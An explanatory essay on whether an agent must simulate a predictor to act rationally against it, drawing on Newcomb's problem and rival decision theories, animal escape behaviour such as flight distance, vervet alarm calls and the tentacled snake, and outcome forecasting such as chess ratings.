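# Must a rational agent simulate a predictor in order to act rationally against it?

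## What does it mean to simulate a predictor, and what does a choice require?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among possible acts, given what it believes and wants. Much of the theory deals with choices in a world that doesn't react to the chooser, such as bets on dice or plans that depend on the weather. A smaller part deals with predictors. A predictor is anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Predictors range from a card player who has learned an opponent's habits to the nearly infallible beings in philosophers' thought experiments.

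Suppose a walker sees a snake lying across a hill path and goes round it. She doesn't know how the snake's nervous system turns a footstep into a strike, but hardly anyone would call her irrational for avoiding it. Suppose she then faces a predictor that has already forecast what she will do and arranged her rewards according to that forecast. She doesn't know how it makes its forecasts either. Whether she must be able to reproduce the predictor's reasoning to have a rational ground for her response depends a good deal on what "reproduce" means and on what a rational choice takes as its inputs.

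### Four kinds of knowledge about a system

Simulating a system, in the strict sense, means running a step-by-step copy of its process and seeing what it does. A mechanism model describes the parts and causes that produce the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone runs it. A gunner who knows a cannon's muzzle velocity, angle and height has a mechanism model, and can work out on paper where the ball will land.

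One can also prove a fact about a system. Suppose a short program runs about a million rounds of arithmetic, discards the result and returns 42. A programmer who reads it can see that the loops must end and that the last line ignores them, so she knows the output for certain without running any of the rounds. Finally, one can have an outcome model, which is a record or rule that gives the likelihood of each result for each act without describing the causes. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster has an excellent outcome model of the game because she knows she will lose, but she can't say which move will beat her.

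Simulating a predictor does not by itself provide a model of its mechanism, because anyone can run a copied program without learning how it works. Each run shows the predictor's behaviour for only one input. A proof may cover every input, but only on the one point proved. An outcome model covers acts and circumstances that resemble those in the record.

Contributors to online decision theory forums came up with the program, the cannon and the chess game while debating a different question, whether a perfect predictor called Omega must run a copy of a person to foresee what she will do. One said no, because anyone can predict that water over a fire will boil without tracking 10^23 molecules. Another agreed about the water but thought it irrelevant, because a person might base her decision on a particular memory, or on physics experiments she does in the room, and Omega would then have to reproduce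 the memory or the experiments. A third thought most people decide more simply, and that it might be enough to know what they have read, how contrarian they are and which answer seems obvious to them. The objection to this was that psychological studies tend to find weak effects, and that the wording of a question can change a decision.

The 42 program was meant as a counterexample to the strongest claim in the argument, that predicting anything perfectly means running a model of it on some hardware, even if only in the head. The claim's defender rejected the counterexample, arguing that the programmer had merely stripped the program down to the part that determines its output and then run that part.

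This changes what the claim means. If every calculation that reaches the right answer counts as a simulation of whatever mattered, then prediction requires simulation by definition, but it doesn't follow that prediction requires a copy. In the strict sense of simulation, the 42 program shows that perfect prediction does not always need a copy, though it doesn't settle whether predicting a human being does. Some processes have no known short cut (one contributor mentioned the colour of a single pixel in a picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal), and a person who ties her choice to an experiment makes herself more like those processes. The answer also depends on how accurate Omega has to be, because a predictor that may occasionally err can use much cruder methods than one that may never err.

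### Who has to simulate whom

All of that concerns what the predictor must do to the agent, which is a separate question from whether the agent must simulate the predictor. Someone convinced that Omega must be running a copy of her may feel that she must somehow run Omega, but the first claim doesn't support the second. In another of the forum exchanges, a contributor who had described Omega as a perfect simulator had to explain that the agent in the argument simulated nothing. The agent only believed that Omega worked by simulation, and reasoned from that belief.

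*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) leaves the predictor's method open. The predictor builds some representation of the agent, which may be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. In her own calculation, the agent uses the fact that the forecast tracks her decision and is right 99 percent of the time. Simulating the predictor would require much more. If the predictor were itself running a copy of the agent, she would have to run a copy of herself running a copy of the predictor, and so on. This regress is reason enough to ask whether she can choose rationally without simulating the predictor.

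### What goes into a choice

The standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. Its slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The sum weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act:

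EU(a) = P(o₁ if a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ if a) × U(o₂) + …

Here *a* is the act and o₁, o₂ and the rest are the possible outcomes. The words "if a" matter because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly treats the probability of passing as fixed, when studying would raise it.

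Some invented numbers show how the formula applies to the walker's problem. If she steps over the snake, she has a 1 in 100 chance of being bitten, and a bite is worth −10,000 to her. If she takes the detour, the lost time is worth −5 to her and the chance of a bite is 1 in 100,000. The expected value is −100 for stepping over and −5.1 for going round, so she goes round. A herpetologist with the same two probabilities and the same dislike of being bitten would get the same answer, because the formula doesn't use anything else the herpetologist knows about venom and muscle.

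That holds in general, because the formula has no term for a nervous system, a program or a method of forecasting. A system's inner workings bear on the choice only through the probabilities of outcomes given acts, so two agents who agree on those probabilities and on the utilities must rank the acts alike, even if one of them understands little about the system. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the agent's picture of what would happen under each act could be just a table giving a probability to each outcome. Knowing the mechanism may still be the best way, or sometimes the only way, to get those probabilities right. The formula also leaves open what "if a" means, which decision theorists have disputed for half a century.

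### Newcomb's problem and the theories that divide over it

The debate began with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being and to have enormous confidence in its ability to predict her choices. As far as she knows, it has never been wrong about her, and it has often been right about other people, many of them similar to her, in the situation she is about to face. This is an outcome model, because Nozick describes the being's track record but not how it makes its predictions.

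The agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made its prediction and left. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
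|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing is better by $1,000. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* because it leaves her richer whatever the predictor has done. Yet people who take one box nearly always get a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always get a thousand. Professional philosophers remain split. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent of them favored two boxes and 31.2 percent favored one.

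Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her doing it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She should therefore one-box. If the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of chooser, one-boxing still has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05 percent, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

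Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her choice cannot change the forecast, so the chance that the opaque box is full is some number p whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, CDT and EDT both maximise expected utility, but EDT requires the states of the world used in the calculation to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent.

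Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which she should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. They compare the agent and the predictor's representation of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, and neither causes the other's answer, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. When the FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she also imagines the forecast changing to match. She therefore gets the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

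FDT and EDT can disagree when an act correlates with an outcome for some reason other than a prediction of the agent's decision. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. The FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on a prediction of her decision, and her decision will not change whether she gets cancer.

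So none of these theories, except perhaps EDT, can work from raw frequencies alone. A CDT agent needs some idea of which way causes run, and an FDT agent has to tell a predictor from a lesion. In Newcomb's problem, the agent only needs to know that the forecast came first and that it was a forecast. In general, this extra knowledge may be hard to get. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory way to infer from observation what depends, in their sense, on a decision procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Others reject the theory outright. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, calls FDT's advice "insane" in several cases, including a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

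Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses among policies instead of individual acts. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, and the agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states this as a procedure in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and, when an input arrives, gives the output that this mapping assigns to it.

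The idea goes back to a forum post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which works through counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Dai's agent examines the code of Omega's prediction routine "to figure out how accurate it is". Although the agent can read the code itself, it extracts only a single quantity, which is how much a policy of paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction. The policy costs $50 on average and gains $5,000 multiplied by that increase, so an agent who wants the most money on average should adopt it if the increase is more than one percentage point.

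### Games, and what an agent may want from a predictor

Game theory covers choices where the other party has interests too. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes a game by its players, the pure strategies open to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose one child hides a coin in either hand and another guesses which hand, with a sweet at stake. In the only equilibrium, both pick left or right with equal probability. Newcomb's problem is not strictly a game in this sense, because the predictor has no preferences about the outcome.

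What an agent needs to know about another system also depends on her goal. The walker wants to avoid the snake, so she treats it as a fixed hazard on the hillside and doesn't need to know which of its muscles would move first.

A player who wants to outguess an opponent needs more specific knowledge. The child who guesses wins more than half the time only if she knows something about where the coin is on this round, and she may not learn that even from a perfect record of how often it has been in the left hand. The chess beginner's outcome model is good enough for refusing a bet on the game but doesn't help in choosing a move.

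An agent may also try to influence the other party by adopting a conditional strategy, a policy of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* finds both hazard and influence in Shakespeare's *Henry V*. At Agincourt, Henry has his French prisoners killed, citing the hazard that they might free themselves and threaten his position. A game theorist could add that the killing influences his own soldiers, who see it, see that the enemy has seen it too, and know what awaits them if they lose. For that to work, Henry needs to know what his men will notice and what they will conclude from it.

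Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a purer case, which they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they arrive. She cannot make him pay, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. His policy about paying can save his life only because her decision depends on her forecast of his. He therefore has to know about that dependence, while the walker did not have to know anything similar about the snake. Threats have the same conditional form, and the target is the one being predicted. Some people argue that a threat fails against a target who cannot simulate the threatener.

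## How do animals and people avoid dangerous animals they do not understand?

Prey animals face the walker's problem far more often than she does, and with much less information. A water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of ponds, can't know anything about the nerves or hunting tactics of whatever is coming towards it, yet it often gets away. Since the 1980s biologists have explained such escapes with a simple economic model based on cues and what the animal stands to lose, leaving out the predator's inner workings.

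### When to run

An animal that notices a distant predator usually goes on feeding and keeps watch rather than running straight away. In 1986 the biologists Ydenberg and Dill proposed that the animal weighs what it would lose by running, such as a meal, against the risk of capture if it stays, which grows as the predator comes closer. As Dill and Ydenberg explain in *The group size – flight distance relationship in water striders* (1987), the animal should flee at the distance where the two are equal, because at any greater distance it does better to wait. Biologists call the distance at which an animal flees the flight initiation distance.

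Cooper and Blumstein (2014), in *Novel effects of monitoring predators on costs of fleeing and not fleeing*, draw the model as two curves. The cost of staying falls with distance from the predator, while the cost of fleeing rises because an animal that leaves early gives up more feeding time. Better food raises the cost of fleeing, so the animal should let the predator come nearer. A more dangerous predator raises the cost of staying, so the animal should leave sooner. According to Cooper and Blumstein, prey weigh these costs only at middle distances, ignoring a predator that is far enough away and fleeing at once from one that appears very close. A large body of evidence from many kinds of prey supports these predictions.

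A later version of the model explicitly represents the animal's estimate of danger using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. According to *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses to high-speed vehicles?*, the estimate depends on how much of the gap the predator has closed since the animal noticed it, and on how fast the predator is approaching compared with the animal's own top speed. Another number represents the animal's past experience and present state. So the animal can estimate the danger using only what it sees of the approach and its own condition and history.

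Dill and Ydenberg tested the 1986 model on newly hatched water striders, which are about 2 mm long. Adults of the species are seven times longer and sometimes eat the young. The experimenters let groups of one to five hungry young feed on a dead house fly, released a hungry adult at the other end of the tank, and measured how close it came before the first of the young fled. Each feeder's own risk falls as the group grows, so larger groups should let the adult come closer. This held for groups of two to five. Single insects, however, let the adult come closer than pairs did, which Dill and Ydenberg attributed to a single insect being less likely to notice the adult in time. One weakness of the test is that single insects reacted in only 20 percent of trials and groups in 28 percent on average, and Dill and Ydenberg couldn't explain the low rates. They also didn't vary the food or the danger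 directly, which they admit would have been more convincing.

Some evidence fits the original model less well. In many bird species, a bird flies off sooner if the predator started its approach from further away, although neither of the model's curves includes starting distance. Part of this effect may be an artefact, because a bird that moves away for unrelated reasons during a long approach can be mistaken for one that fled. Cooper and Blumstein cite an analysis that allowed for such movements and still found the effect in two of four species. They suggest that birds flee sooner because keeping watch distracts them from feeding, and because a predator that keeps coming is more likely to have seen them. If they are right about persistence, the bird learns something about the predator's intentions from the length of the approach, without modelling how the predator forms them.

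### Why most alarms are false

Often the prey can't see the predator at all. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise which a lion might have made. Suppose that running always saves the animal. Running then costs the same amount, *c*, whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and a large amount, *L*, if there is one. In Nesse's example *c* is 100 calories and *L* is 10,000:

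| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 100 |
| Stay | 10,000 | 0 |

If the probability of a lion is *p*, staying costs *p* × *L* on average. Running is cheaper when

*c* < *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

The animal should therefore flee when the probability of attack exceeds what it loses by fleeing divided by what it loses by being caught. Here that ratio is 100/10,000, so any chance of a lion attack above 1 percent is enough. Similarly, in Ydenberg and Dill's model, the probability of capture rises as the predator approaches, until fleeing is worth the loss.

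An animal that follows this rule will usually flee when there is no danger. Nesse concludes that 99 percent of the flights in his example will be false alarms, and compares them to those of smoke detectors, which people tolerate because a missed fire is so much worse. The 99 percent applies only to noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to come from lions, so its overall share of false alarms will be lower. That share will still be high, so even a hundred false alarms wouldn't show that the animal had misjudged the danger.

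*Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, an earlier and longer treatment by Nesse, uses the example of an impala that loses 300 kilocalories by fleeing and 300,000 by failing to flee from a predator, which lowers the threshold for fleeing to a one-in-a-thousand chance of danger. The impala's evidence is the volume of the noise and its experience of how often predators and harmless animals make noises that loud. Nesse points out that the impala doesn't calculate any of this. It only needs a nervous system that reacts to the relative likelihood of danger, and natural selection can produce one because impalas with badly set thresholds leave fewer offspring.

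The calculation can also allow for running that doesn't always work. In the general rule that Nesse (2004) proposed in *What's Your Law?*, the animal compares what it loses by defending itself with how much the defence reduces the expected harm. If running only halves the damage from a lion, it saves 5,000 calories instead of 10,000, and the threshold doubles to 2 percent. An animal can learn from experience how much running helps, or inherit a tendency that reflects it, without learning why lions sometimes give up.

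### What more knowledge about a snake is worth

Better information still helps. Nesse notes that if lions and harmless animals sound less alike, an animal can have fewer false alarms without taking more risk. Reworking the walker's problem with new, invented numbers shows how much a given piece of knowledge is worth and when it has no value.

Suppose a walker meets a snake on a hill path. A detour is perfectly safe but means a loss of 5 units, while a venomous bite means a loss of 1,000. On this hill, 20 percent of snakes are venomous, and those bite 10 percent of the people who pass them. The rest are harmless. If she passes the snake without knowing which kind it is, her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 units. That is more than the loss from the detour, so she takes the detour. Nesse's rule gives the same answer, because the 2 percent chance of a venomous bite exceeds the threshold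 of 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent.

Now suppose she can identify the species before she chooses. Four times in five the snake is harmless, and she walks past and loses nothing. One time in five it is venomous. Walking past would then mean an average loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so she takes the detour and loses 5. Before she looks, her expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 5 if she can't identify the snake, so knowing the species is worth 4 to her. If finding out means a loss of more than 4, because she'd have to go too close or spend ten minutes with a field guide, she should just take the detour.

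Once she knows the species, learning how its venom and muscles work does not help her make this choice if the chance of a bite stays at 10 percent. Information is useful for a decision only if something she might learn would change what she does.

With a perfect simulation of this particular snake, she would also know whether it would bite her if she passed. She would then detour only for the 2 snakes in 100 that would give her a venomous bite, for an expected loss of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

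| What she learns before choosing | Whom she goes round | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a snake | Every snake | 5 |
| Its species | Venomous snakes | 1 |
| Its species, and how its venom and muscles work | Venomous snakes | 1 |
| Whether it would bite her | Venomous snakes that would bite | 0.1 |

The simulation is worth at most 0.9 more than the species name, and any other method that gave the same forecast would be worth the same.

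These values depend on how hard the snake is to avoid. Suppose the detour means climbing a cliff, which counts as a loss of 150. She now passes every snake, even one she knows to be venomous, because passing a venomous snake has an expected loss of only 100. Knowing the species therefore no longer helps her, but a perfect forecast of the bite would reduce her expected loss from 20 to 3, since she would climb only 2 times in 100. She could get by with so little knowledge of the snake before because avoiding it was easy, and a detailed forecast can be worth a good deal when avoidance is hard.

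### Monkeys and bears

Vervet monkeys sort predators by how to respond to them. *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling* summarizes the classic studies in Kenya, where adults gave at least three distinct alarm calls, one for threats from the air, one for predators on the ground and one for snakes. Monkeys that heard the call for an aerial threat ran into the bushes. They climbed trees when they heard the call for a ground predator, and they stood on two legs and scanned the ground when they heard the call for a snake. A monkey that responds to the calls this way can reach the right kind of refuge from a leopard without knowing how leopards stalk.

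Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, measured the acoustic structure of vervet alarm calls and could distinguish well between those for leopards, eagles and snakes. But vervets make similar sounds when they are being aggressive to one another, so a bark doesn't always mean a predator. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* describes a 2019 field experiment on how listeners deal with this ambiguity. The experimenters chose two barks by one adult male in a South African group, one given at a predator on the ground and the other during a confrontation with a rival group. The two kinds of bark sound very much alike. They played barks to eight adult females in 16 trials, half of them during such confrontations and half at other times. The females' responses depended on the situation, which suggests that they combine the call with other evidence, as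 Nesse's impala combines the noise with what it knows about the neighbourhood.

The caller's identity seems to matter less. For *Limited geographic variation in the acoustic structure*, a comparison of monkey barks across Africa, researchers played barks to 11 adult males in four South African groups. A model leopard had provoked all of the barks, but some came from males in the listener's own group, some from strangers of the same subspecies and some from green monkeys, a related species in West Africa. The responses varied little. Vervets may also learn about a new danger from one another very quickly. In the social-learning experiment, researchers showed wild groups two soft toys. At the first meeting, some of the monkeys heard a familiar adult's alarm call, while others heard a different call or nothing. There is only preliminary evidence that one such meeting is enough.

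People use records of past encounters instead of inherited calls. *Efficacy of Bear Deterrent Spray in Alaska* (Smith, Herrero and colleagues, 2008) covers 83 incidents between 1985 and 2006 in which someone used red pepper spray on a bear, 72 of them in self-defence. The spray stopped the bear's unwanted behaviour in 92 percent of uses on brown bears, 90 percent on black bears and 100 percent on polar bears, though there were only two polar bears. According to BYU, Smith's university, the bear was about 12 feet away on average when sprayed. A hiker can use these figures without knowing how the spray affects a bear's body.

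The figures cover only incidents in which people used spray. Without a randomly chosen group of unsprayed bears for comparison, we can't tell how many would have turned away anyway, which matters when choosing whether to spray. Hikers were also involved in 35 percent of the incidents and bear management in another 30 percent, and people who manage bears may handle a spray can better than most.

Readers have tried to fill the gap with Smith's separate study of firearms. The popular conclusion was that spray must be better than a gun, because spray is 98 percent effective while a person with a gun is as likely to be injured as a person with no defence. The magazine Outside printed this more than once before its writer retracted it. Smith told the magazine that there had been "no thought of comparing the two". People may use guns and spray in different situations, and this may explain any difference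 in the results.

The average success rate of bear spray also may not apply to every kind of bear. In an earlier study reported by the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska, Herrero found that spray appeared not to deter black bears used to human food and garbage. In four sudden encounters with aggressive black bears, the spray stopped the aggression every time, but none of the bears left. The samples were too small for firm conclusions. If the pattern is real, it would help a camper to know whether the local bears raid bins, just as it helps to know the species of a snake.

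### Prey that do not recognise the danger

All of these animals and people rely on cues that accompanied danger in the past. The rule fails when a predator doesn't give the cue. Ecologists call this prey naivety, the failure to recognise an unfamiliar predator and respond properly. Introduced predators affect native prey about twice as much as native predators do, and *Novel predators emit novel cues* names naivety as the usual explanation. The paper uses smells to test an assumption behind that explanation, because most mammals rely heavily on smell to detect predators. A well-set threshold for the old smells doesn't help if a newcomer smells like nothing the prey has met.

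Prey can also recognise a new predator but respond in the wrong way. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape-scale biological control*, a paper on the return of the pine marten to parts of Europe, reviews a scheme that distinguishes this from failing to recognise the predator at all. In Nesse's terms, failing to recognise the predator is a bad estimate of *p*. An animal that freezes in front of a predator that hunts by smell may have a good estimate of *p* but be wrong about how much freezing will help.

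*Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* lists introduced predators, especially mammals, as a major cause of extinctions of wild vertebrates and of failed attempts to reintroduce endangered species. Prey naivety is only part of the explanation it gives. Introduced predators also often live at very high densities, because nothing larger hunts them and prey is plentiful, so even a wary animal would meet them too often.

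Prey can lose and regain the ability to recognise predators, sometimes quickly. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites one study in which prey lost this ability within 130 years of isolation, and another in which prey regained it within a single generation after the old predators returned. It also cites skinks, a family of lizards, that avoided newly arrived black rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years. The skinks had apparently learned or evolved a response to rats in general. This response worked without any understanding of rats, but only because the new rats were similar enough to the ones the skinks' ancestors had met, which an animal cannot check in advance.

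### A snake that predicts

A predator can also give a cue that its prey knows well and use the prey's response against it. The tentacled snake of Southeast Asia is an aquatic snake that eats only fish. Most fish have a very fast escape reflex called the C-start. When a sound or disturbance in the water reaches one side of the fish, a giant nerve cell on that side makes the muscles on the other side contract. The fish bends into a C shape, turning away from the disturbance, and darts off. Small fish can begin this turn 6 milliseconds after the shock wave of a strike, and the snake's head takes about 25 milliseconds to reach them, so the fish ought to escape.

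The biologist Kenneth Catania filmed tentacled snakes at up to 2,000 frames per second to find out why fish often fail to escape them. The snake lies still with its neck bent into a J and waits for a fish to swim into the hollow between its head and body. Catania (2017) describes in *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* how the snake twitches part of its neck on the far side of the fish a few milliseconds before it strikes. The fish flees from the twitch, towards the snake's jaws about 80 percent of the time, and some fish swim straight into its mouth.

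If the fish lies at a right angle to the jaws, the twitch sends it sideways instead, and the snake strikes where the fish's head is about to be. The snake can't be following the fish with its eyes, because it begins its strike before the fish moves and pulls its eyes in as it strikes. When some fish turned the wrong way, towards the twitch, the snake still struck where a normal turn would have taken them. The science blog NeuroDojo (2009), discussing Catania's first report, noted that a fish that turns the wrong way usually gets away.

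Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, asked whether the snakes learn the trick. He hand-fed newborn snakes dead fish, then let them strike at a live minnow that they could see but not touch under a sheet of clear plastic. The disturbance from the twitch passed through the plastic, so the minnow still made C-starts. It made 88 in 100 trials with ten snakes, and 74 of those went away from the twitch. The snakes' strikes passed on average 5.3 mm to the side of where the fish's head had been, in the direction of the usual escape. When Catania replaced the plastic with glass, which blocked the disturbance, the minnow didn't react. Two snakes, with ten strikes each, still aimed to the side, by 6.0 mm on average. Catania used the same minnow for all 120 trials, though he later confirmed with other fish, including a second species, that the twitch sets off the reflex and that sight of the snake doesn't.

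If a reflex counts as a choice, the tentacled snake is a predictor, and the experiment with the glass shows that it acts on its forecast even when the fish does something else. It doesn't simulate the fish in any ordinary sense. A newborn snake has never seen a C-start, and its aim evolved because its ancestors ate better when they struck to that side. It inherits something close to an outcome model with a single entry, the likely position of a fish's head after a twitch.

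For decades, bait collectors in the southeastern United States made a living from an escape response in earthworms without knowing its cause. They drive a wooden stake into the ground and rub it with iron, and hundreds of worms come up. Charles Darwin had passed on the idea that worms flee trembling ground because they take it for a mole. Catania tested this idea in Florida and found that the stake's vibrations overlap in frequency with those of a digging mole. He also found that when a real mole digs nearby, worms rush to the surface, where moles don't chase them. Only 3 of 250 worms surfaced in heavy simulated rain, so rain didn't explain the behaviour.

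In both cases the prey is still following a good policy. Catania uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's term "rare enemy effect" for an uncommon predator exploiting a response that usually helps the prey. Suppose, with invented figures, that turning away from a disturbance saves a fish from 90 percent of ordinary attacks and 20 percent of attacks by tentacled snakes, while turning towards it saves the fish from 20 percent of ordinary attacks and 90 percent of snake attacks. If one attack in a hundred comes from a tentacled snake, a fish that always turns away survives 89.3 percent of attacks, and a fish that always turns towards the disturbance survives 20.7 percent. The fish can't tell the snake's twitch from other disturbances, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way, and turning away works best overall even though the snake exploits it. For this reason Catania doubts that fish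 will ever evolve a defence.

Predators like this seem to be uncommon. In the Vanderbilt University press release *Water snake with a unique angle* (2009), Catania says he could find no report of another predator with a similar ability to both influence and predict its prey. He cites work on a milder case, the painted redstart, a bird that uses its conspicuous tail and plumage to make insects flee. In another milder case, some prey turn to face a predator they have noticed, which Cooper and Blumstein report can deter pursuit. This signal works only if the predator is less inclined to chase prey that has seen it. Such a predator comes close to acting on a forecast of the prey's escape, although a learned or inherited reluctance to chase alert animals would have the same effect.

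The snake on the hill path reacts to the walker's footstep after it falls and doesn't forecast her choice. Her passing causes the risk of a bite, so CDT and EDT give her the same probabilities. FDT does too, since nothing in the snake represents her decision. Her detour therefore doesn't favor any of these theories. It shows only that she can choose well without a model of how the snake works. To extend this to a predictor, one has to show that she can still get the right probabilities when the outcome depends on a forecast of what she will do.

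A fish that could reason would misjudge its chances of escaping a tentacled snake if it relied on its experience with other predators, because turning away from them nearly always worked. It could correct the mistake without knowing anything about the snake's brain. Catania found that the best way to understand the snake's hunting was to study the fish's nervous system. The fish would need to know that a tentacled snake had caused the disturbance, and that these snakes aim where fish usually turn. It could then turn the other way and would probably live. If most fish did the same, however, selection would favour snakes that aimed at the new spot. The fish would then have to know how the snakes' aim follows the habits of fish, or else turn too unpredictably for any snake to anticipate.

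## How far can an outcome be predicted without knowing the mechanism?

A fish facing a tentacled snake needs to know where the next strike will land, but many other choices require only a forecast of the outcome, which people can often make without knowing the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men's chess apart. His guess at either man's next move would be the best move he could find himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player. Although this belief never changes his forecast of a move, he argues that it is a vague but falsifiable forecast of the final position, which will probably be one of the enormous number in which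 Kasparov has won.

### A result without the moves

Chess ratings put a number on this kind of forecast. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the gap between two ratings yields an expected score for the next game, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

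Suppose someone offers a beginner a bet on her own game against a player rated 800 points above her. She stakes $10 and collects $500 if she wins. Ignoring draws, she wins about one time in a hundred, so she can calculate before the game starts that the bet is worth 0.01 × $500 − 0.99 × $10 = −$4.90 to her, and she should decline. She should accept only if the prize is more than $990.

A chess player can't predict exactly how a stronger opponent will move. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains why using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play those moves herself, and she would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.

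The argument applies only to foreseeing every move, in any position that might come up, in time to use the prediction. A beginner can often foresee an obvious recapture, and she might even predict nine moves in ten and still lose every game because of the tenth. The argument has one exception. If she owned a copy of the program, she could run it to foresee every move and play as well as Deep Blue for as long as she kept it running. So a weaker player needs something close to a simulation to predict all of a stronger player's moves, but she can predict the result from their two ratings alone.

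### What the forecaster has to know instead

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had started from a different house. He contrasts this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute. If the coin starts on heads, he can predict that it will show heads after a hundred minutes, but he can also predict that it will show tails after 37. With the friend, he can predict only where the journey will end.

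Yudkowsky knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city well enough to drive across it. Yudkowsky doesn't need to know any of the streets to predict the outcome.

One reader of the post objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably, and everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, but that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another reader replied that the two forecasts rest on different information. If you know the chances of each bounce, you can show that the ball will reach the bottom without considering where it is heading. An onlooker can't infer that Kasparov will win from the chances she gives each of his moves, because she would give the same chances for Mr. G. She also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it. This reply is right about the onlooker's rough guesses. Someone with accurate probabilities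 for both players in every position could play the game out thousands of times and count the wins, but that would be a simulation.

A third reader found none of this strange. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the actions change to suit the circumstances. He knows exactly how a thermostat works and almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his moves, but he can predict both results in the same way, since Kasparov's record shows that he can beat ordinary masters. Such predictions may fail when conditions are harder than any on record. A heater that has kept a room at 20°C through ten mild winters may be too weak for a severe one, and he couldn't tell this from its record.

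The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used a chess computer to sort out such forecasts in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He distinguished three "stances" that a person can take towards a system in order to predict it:

| Stance | What the forecaster uses | What she must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the parts and the laws of nature | That she has measured the state well enough and can do the calculation |
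| Design | What the system's parts are for and how they fit together | That it works as its designer intended |
| Intentional | The system's goals and what it has information about | That it chooses sensible means to its goals |

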